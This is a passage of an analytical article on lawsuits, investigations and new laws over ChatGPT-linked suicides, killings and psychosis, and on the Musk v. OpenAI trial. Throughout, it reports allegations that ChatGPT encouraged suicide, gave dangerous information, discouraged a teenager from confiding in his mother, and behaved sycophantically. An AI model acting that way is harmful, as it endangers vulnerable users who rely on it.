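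Coordination means one judge manages the shared evidence and legal questions, but each case can still have its own trial. This should save a lot of work, since the lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight cases alone. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's parents and Adams's estate opposed it. They may have feared delay, because the order paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over.

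Four of the November suits make the unusual claim that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter. These are still civil suits, in which breaking a safety law can help prove negligence. Proving that OpenAI acted deliberately is difficult because ChatGPT has no intentions that a court recognizes, so the families may have to show what people at OpenAI knew and intended.

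Later suits raise different legal questions.

| Filed | Who is suing | Question raised |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | Can the estate of a man who killed someone blame the chatbot for his own suicide? |
| May 2026 | The widow of Tiru Chabba, killed in the Florida State University shooting | Must OpenAI protect people whom a user might attack? |
| June 2026 | The mother of a 24-year-old Canadian woman | Did ChatGPT's design lead to her suicide? |
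| October 2026 | The parents of Mathias Habib, 15 | Can a chatbot cause the suicide of someone with no known mental illness? |
| October 2026 | Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived | Did ChatGPT cause their psychosis? |
| October 2026 | The parents of a woman with epilepsy | Did ChatGPT in effect practise medicine without a licence? |

The Habib case may matter because OpenAI could not easily argue that the illness came first, as it does about Raine. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group representing the family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is the plaintiffs' account, and families often don't know what a teenager is hiding. The group expects this suit and the Hill and Works suits to join the coordinated cases.

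Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the suit over the woman with epilepsy. She apparently did not intend to die, so the suit avoids the problem of a deliberate act. A medical expert could also explain how ChatGPT's alleged advice may have led to her seizure much more easily than anyone could explain why a person chose suicide.

These suits bring the total to 20, counting the twelve coordinated cases and one that the judge left out because he had no proof of proper notice. The true total is probably higher, since two of the legal groups wrote in November 2025 that they were investigating dozens of other possible claims. None of the 20 appears to have a verdict, an announced settlement or a firm trial date.

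### Two estates, one killing

OpenAI has lost one early argument over the deaths of Adams and Soelberg. Adams's estate is suing in state court over her killing, and Soelberg's is suing in federal court over his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it overlapped so much with the state one.

Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that the two deaths raise different questions. GPT-4o might have caused Adams's death by encouraging violence towards others without causing Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one danger and not the other, which would affect whether it should have warned users. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the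 allegations were true.

Adams's estate probably has the more sympathetic case. She had not used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't accuse her of misusing it. A jury hearing the claim by Soelberg's estate would have to consider that he killed her.

### Blaming the user

Tesla and OpenAI both argue in their defense that the user broke the rules, that the product gave warnings, and that something other than the product caused the death.

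| Question | Tesla on McGee | OpenAI on Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|
| What rule did the user break? | A driver must supervise Autopilot at all times | The terms of use forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm |
| What warning did he get? | The manual and the car told drivers to stay attentive | ChatGPT pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
| What else caused the death? | He pressed the accelerator and looked for his phone | He had had suicidal thoughts for years and found information elsewhere |
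| What is the best reply? | Tesla let him use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for | ChatGPT also gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his mother |

In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI will have difficulty arguing this because it had trained its models since early 2023 to handle requests about self-harm, which shows it expected some people to make them. NHTSA likewise described the misuse of Autopilot as foreseeable.

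Even foreseeable misuse can reduce the damages. If a jury found OpenAI responsible for Adam's death but assigned him 67% of the fault, as the Florida jury did with McGee, Adam's parents would receive 33% of the compensation. A jury would probably assign him less fault, because he was ill and the law compares a 16-year-old's conduct with that of other people his age.

The more than 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence against the claim that it failed to warn Adam, but they are weaker evidence that ChatGPT's design was safe. If ChatGPT recommended a crisis line and later gave him information that helped him die, a jury could reasonably find that ChatGPT had warned him but was still defective.

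### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

US courts rarely hold publishers liable when someone acts on a book or a film, because the First Amendment protects speech. Product liability law has traditionally covered physical products. An AI company can therefore argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech and that the chatbot is a service rather than a product.

The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), the company compared her suit to ones over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed, and argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas".

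On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit continue, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also found that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

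At an early stage of the case, Conway declined to rule that Character.AI's output is protected speech, and she could have changed her mind after seeing more evidence. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that the output is not protected speech.

The judge never had to decide the question, because Character.AI and Google, both defendants, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. Plaintiffs can still cite the ruling as an example, but California judges don't have to follow it.

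The distinction between a defective app and harmful ideas will be hard to apply to ChatGPT. Failing to stop a conversation after repeated signs that a user is suicidal looks like a design fault, while a sentence telling someone that death is freedom looks more like an idea. Sycophancy is in between, because OpenAI's training affects how likely it is, but users encounter it only as words.

The same argument has already come up in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. Chabba's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No court appears to have issued a final ruling on whether ChatGPT's replies are a product or protected speech.

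OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law fits ChatGPT poorly because OpenAI's own system writes the replies. It might fit better when ChatGPT only quotes someone else's web page.

### Why a suicide is harder to prove than a crash

A driver who hits someone while looking for his phone does so by accident, and carmakers know that drivers get distracted. Suicide, by contrast, is usually deliberate, and courts have traditionally treated it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They have made exceptions, for example when a defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse, or when a hospital was responsible for a patient's safety.

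A California precedent may help OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that its duty to ChatGPT users is no greater than a pastor's duty to the people he counsels. The families could reply that the pastors were not selling a product, and that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide as well as failing to prevent it.

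Crash investigators can often tell what would have happened if a car had braked. Nobody can replay a suicide with a better chatbot. Suppose that harmful replies make users k times as likely to die as similar users who receive good ones. For every k deaths among the first group, one would have happened anyway. The chance that the replies caused any particular death is then:

(k − 1) ÷ k

If ChatGPT's replies raise the risk of death by half, the chance that they caused a given death is 33%. If they double the risk, the chance is 50%, which is just short of "more likely than not". A family with only statistics would therefore need to show that the replies more than doubled the risk. A smaller increase can be enough if there is also evidence about the individual, such as a transcript in which someone hesitates, receives encouragement and dies soon afterwards. This kind of evidence is stronger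 in Shamblin's case than in that of Ceccanti, who may have stopped using ChatGPT before he died.

The same calculation shows that lawsuits can miss a large harm that is spread across many people. If ChatGPT raised every user's risk of suicide by 1%, it could cause about 800 deaths a year. But the chance that it had caused any particular user's suicide would be about 1%, and no family could win on that basis.

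Killings by users are difficult for another reason, which is that a person has chosen to commit a crime. In a car crash, the car itself does the harm, and a carmaker clearly owes some care to people near its cars. OpenAI says that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California has required therapists since 1976 to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, but it is far from settled whether any such duty extends to a chatbot company. OpenAI would have a weaker claim of ignorance about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because its employees had reportedly discussed the attacker months earlier.

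The chatbot cases have one advantage, a log of every word the product produced. Huang's and Benavides's lawyers had to reconstruct what the cars did from sensor data and damaged vehicles.

### Government investigations

Public authorities can act against a dangerous product without proving that it caused a particular death. In September 2025, four months before the exchange, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Altman's OpenAI and Musk's xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

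Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, and by June 2026 he had filed what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first lawsuit by a US state against the company and Altman. In July 2026, Uthmeier signed the brief asking the appeals court to overturn the Benavides verdict. The cases differ legally, but Florida was asking one court to hold an AI company responsible for its users' harm and another to free Tesla from liability for a driver's crash.

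Texas later sued OpenAI and Altman too, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The suit relies on consumer protection law, which concerns how OpenAI treated its customers in general, so the state may avoid much of the argument about why any one person died.

### New laws on chatbots

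New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than three weeks before Musk's warning. It requires companies to publish a procedure for preventing companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever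 is greater.

ChatGPT seems to fall under California's definition, which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's definition is narrower, and OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship.

Neither law would necessarily have saved Adam Raine, since a company can refer a user to crisis services and still fail to protect him. California's rule against producing dangerous content addresses his case more directly, but its effect depends on how good a procedure the courts require.

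The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves. The ban would not protect adults, who made up most of the ChatGPT users whose deaths were known by the day of Musk's warning.

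## How did the exchange relate to Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI?

The January 2026 exchange took place three months before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its origins as a charity and sought up to $134 billion. In May a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. She had told the lawyers that the dangers of AI were not on trial, so the case did not test what either man had said about deaths. The lawsuit and the rivalry behind it gave both men a motive to discredit each other, which is a good reason not to take either man's word but doesn't show that either was wrong.

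### The founding dispute

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it announced that Musk had committed to donating up to $1 billion over time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He gave about $38 million, roughly 60% of its early funding. In 2023 he posted that he had given $100 million, but later admitted under oath that this was a mistake.

In 2017 the founders realized they needed far more money for computing power and began to discuss a for-profit arm. Altman testified that Musk at first wanted total control of it and suggested he should own 90%, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily log of the trial. Musk also wanted Tesla to take over OpenAI. The other founders refused, and Musk left in 2018.

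OpenAI then created a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns, and Microsoft put in $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. Musk started xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and dropped the limit on returns.

Musk argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken money given to a charity and used it to build a business that made people rich. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he would run it. OpenAI and Altman also called the lawsuit harassment meant to weaken a competitor of xAI.

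### The claim for $134 billion

In January 2026, shortly before the exchange on X, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury. Musk then told the court how much he thought OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained. NDTV reported the figures for each company:

| Alleged gain | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.5 billion | $109.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.3 billion | $25.1 billion |
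| Total | $78.8 billion | $134.5 billion |

The higher total is about 3,500 times what Musk gave because his expert, C. Paul Wazzan, treated the donations much like an early investment in a start-up. According to Local News Matters, Wazzan estimated what share of the young organization Musk's money and help represented, then applied an adjusted percentage to OpenAI's current value.

Wazzan put Musk's share at 50–75%, based on Musk's part of the early donations, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, his stake in xAI and his non-financial help. Wazzan probably applied these percentages to roughly the value of the non-profit's stake in OpenAI, not the value of the whole company. The low estimate for OpenAI is half of $131 billion, and the non-profit's 26% was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. That figure is inferred from Microsoft's 27%, which was worth $135 billion at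 the time.

The method is open to question because donors don't normally receive a share of what a charity later becomes. Gonzalez Rogers allowed Wazzan to present it anyway. She said she had to decide whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with it.

Musk's lawyers later said he would give any damages to OpenAI's charitable foundation. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the company's conversion into a for-profit. Either would have disrupted xAI's main rival, so Musk could have benefited from winning even without keeping the money.

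### The verdict and the appeal

Musk posted a series of attacks on OpenAI's leaders the day before testimony began in Oakland on 28 April. Gonzalez Rogers asked both sides to control their "propensity to use social media to make things worse", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

Microsoft's lawyer also used one of Musk's old posts against him in court, Piedmont Exedra reports. In September 2020, Musk had written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The date mattered because he had three years to sue after learning enough to do so. Musk answered that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had then reassured him. He testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen, and that the real theft took place in 2023.

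The nine jurors didn't accept this. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, they unanimously found that he had sued too late, so they never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury's role was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day.

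Both sides then overstated what the jury had found. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocrite's hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. But the jury found that Musk had missed a deadline, which doesn't show why he sued. Musk correctly said that nobody had ruled on the merits, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". But he also wrote, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, which the jury hadn't found.

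Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested Musk might struggle on appeal because his deadline to sue depends on facts. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

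Musk's original lawsuit also claims that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition, but Gonzalez Rogers set those claims aside for a later phase. xAI has separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it poached xAI engineers to obtain trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case, and in August xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to revive it, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

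### What the court heard about deaths, Grok and Autopilot

Musk had brought up suicides linked to ChatGPT long before the trial, in a deposition where he contrasted it with Grok. TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* says he was answering questions about an open letter he signed in 2023, which called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. At the trial, Savitt read from a deposition dated September 2025, which supports the date Particle.news gives for the remark. Musk was therefore making this criticism well before the exchange on X, though he was already suing OpenAI.

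Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI and Grok. She mostly refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), because Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". But she said she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI.

She was stricter about harm caused by chatbots. Musk's lawyers wanted to ask about ChatGPT's part in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets* reports that she did not want to hear about scandals caused by AI models, although the lawyers could ask how each company approached safety. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live, understood this to rule out Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as well, so the restriction protected both companies from embarrassing evidence.

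Savitt asked Musk whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk. Musk said it does, and agreed that xAI has the same problem. Savitt also asked about Grok, but *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026) notes that he soon moved on. Later, one of Musk's witnesses, a former OpenAI employee, conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She called this her "speculative opinion", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

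The testimony closest to Musk's warning came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Russell's list of AI's dangers included emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. The judge had barred him from discussing the danger of human extinction. Autopilot seems to have come up only in passing, when Brockman recalled fearing that an AI project at Tesla might get drawn into work on Autopilot.

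### Reactions to the exchange

TechRadar (2026) called Altman's reply to Musk "rather more heartfelt than the usual bland corporate boilerplate" and read its second half as implying that Musk was in no position to make such accusations, given Tesla's record.

Other commentators made a similar point about both men during the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the testimony that no AI leader can easily claim to be morally better than the others. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026), Max Chafkin said both sides were giving up the "moral high ground". Laura Reiley's public criticism of Altman that October concerned his Vanity Fair interview, not his argument with Musk.

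These commentators were judging the two men, but someone deciding whether to let a depressed relative use ChatGPT needs to know whether Musk's warning was right. It could be right even if he was in no position to give it.

### "Every accusation is a confession"

Taken literally, Altman's closing jibe is an argument with two premises:

1. Musk accuses ChatGPT of contributing to deaths.
2. Anyone who accuses others of something is doing it himself.
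3. Therefore, Musk's own products contribute to deaths.

The first premise is true, but the second is false as a general rule, since a doctor who doesn't sell cigarettes can accuse tobacco companies of killing people. The same rule would also turn Altman's accusation that Tesla had released an unsafe product into a confession that ChatGPT is unsafe.

Altman was presumably mocking Musk, not proposing a rule. He also didn't need the saying to support its conclusion, because he had cited the Autopilot deaths as separate evidence. But that conclusion is only about Musk's products, and ChatGPT could still be dangerous even if Autopilot had killed far more than 50 people.

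A reader might go further and reason as follows:

1. Musk owns a rival chatbot and is suing OpenAI.
2. He would therefore have reason to attack ChatGPT whether or not it was dangerous.
3. Therefore, his criticism of ChatGPT is false.

Altman never made this argument explicitly, but his reply encourages it. The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow from them. If Musk would have criticized ChatGPT whether or not it was safe, his criticism is almost no evidence either way, and discounting it doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe.

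Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that ChatGPT is dangerous for people in crisis. You also think there is a 90% chance that Musk would warn people about it if it were dangerous, and an 80% chance that he would do so if it were not. After reading his warning, you should raise your estimate only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 33%

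Now suppose the warning comes from a psychiatrist with no stake in the matter, who would give it 60% of the time if ChatGPT were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. Your estimate of the probability that ChatGPT is dangerous should rise to 72%. Musk's interest makes his warning much weaker evidence than the psychiatrist's, but it would be evidence that ChatGPT is safe only if he were more likely to warn people about a safe chatbot than about a dangerous one.

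### When motive and hypocrisy matter

A speaker's motive matters most when a claim rests on his word, as with Altman's impression of Autopilot from a single ride and his assurance that OpenAI does its best to protect vulnerable users. It matters much less when anyone can check the evidence. For example, Stein-Erik Soelberg published his own conversations with ChatGPT, and Musk's dislike of OpenAI does not change what they contain.

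The bereaved families suing OpenAI also have a financial interest. That is a reason to read the full transcripts where possible, but not to assume that the quoted messages are harmless.

A biased critic can also mislead people with true statements by choosing the worst facts and leaving out the context. Both men gave figures without the context needed to judge them. The post Musk shared counted deaths without mentioning how many people use ChatGPT. Altman accused Musk of inconsistency but used a double standard in the same reply. He supplied that context for ChatGPT, then counted Autopilot deaths without saying how far people had driven with it.

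Altman did have a point about Musk, who also judges the two products differently. Musk defends Autopilot as an improvement in safety overall, despite the deaths linked to it, but he treated a much smaller number of deaths linked to ChatGPT as a reason to keep people away from it. To be consistent, he should either warn people about Autopilot too or judge ChatGPT by whether it saves more people than it kills, though the inconsistency alone doesn't show which he should do.

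Hypocrisy can also be evidence of what someone believes, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy used it this way in her closing argument. She asked why Musk had set up xAI as a for-profit company if he really thought that only a non-profit should develop advanced AI. This was a fair question, because the case partly concerned what Musk had wanted and understood. He had already given a good answer when Savitt asked why he had never formed a non-profit to pursue such AI: "I did. I created OpenAI."

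Eddy's argument would be much weaker if applied to the deaths, because ChatGPT replies to someone who is suicidal in the same way whether Musk sincerely believes it is dangerous or said so only to hurt a competitor.

### The same test applied to Musk

Musk testified that OpenAI can't be safe because it seeks profit, Axios reported. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) points out that he was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while overlooking his own.

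A profit motive makes some failures more likely. A company that earns money when people enjoy its chatbot may be tempted to make it flatter them. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, despite its testers' doubts, is evidence that something like this can happen. But a profit motive alone doesn't show that a chatbot is unsafe. Grok is also made for profit, so judging either chatbot requires testing it and looking at what its company did.

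Savitt asked Musk whether he had looked at the safety information on OpenAI's website, and Musk answered that he didn't think it had credibility. OpenAI does have an interest in good results, but it also publishes some unflattering ones, including the finding that a newer model broke its self-harm rules about three times as often as the one before. People rarely invent facts that hurt their own side, so such admissions deserve more trust than the company's praise for itself. Musk's admission that xAI shares the safety risk he sees in OpenAI deserves more trust for the same reason.
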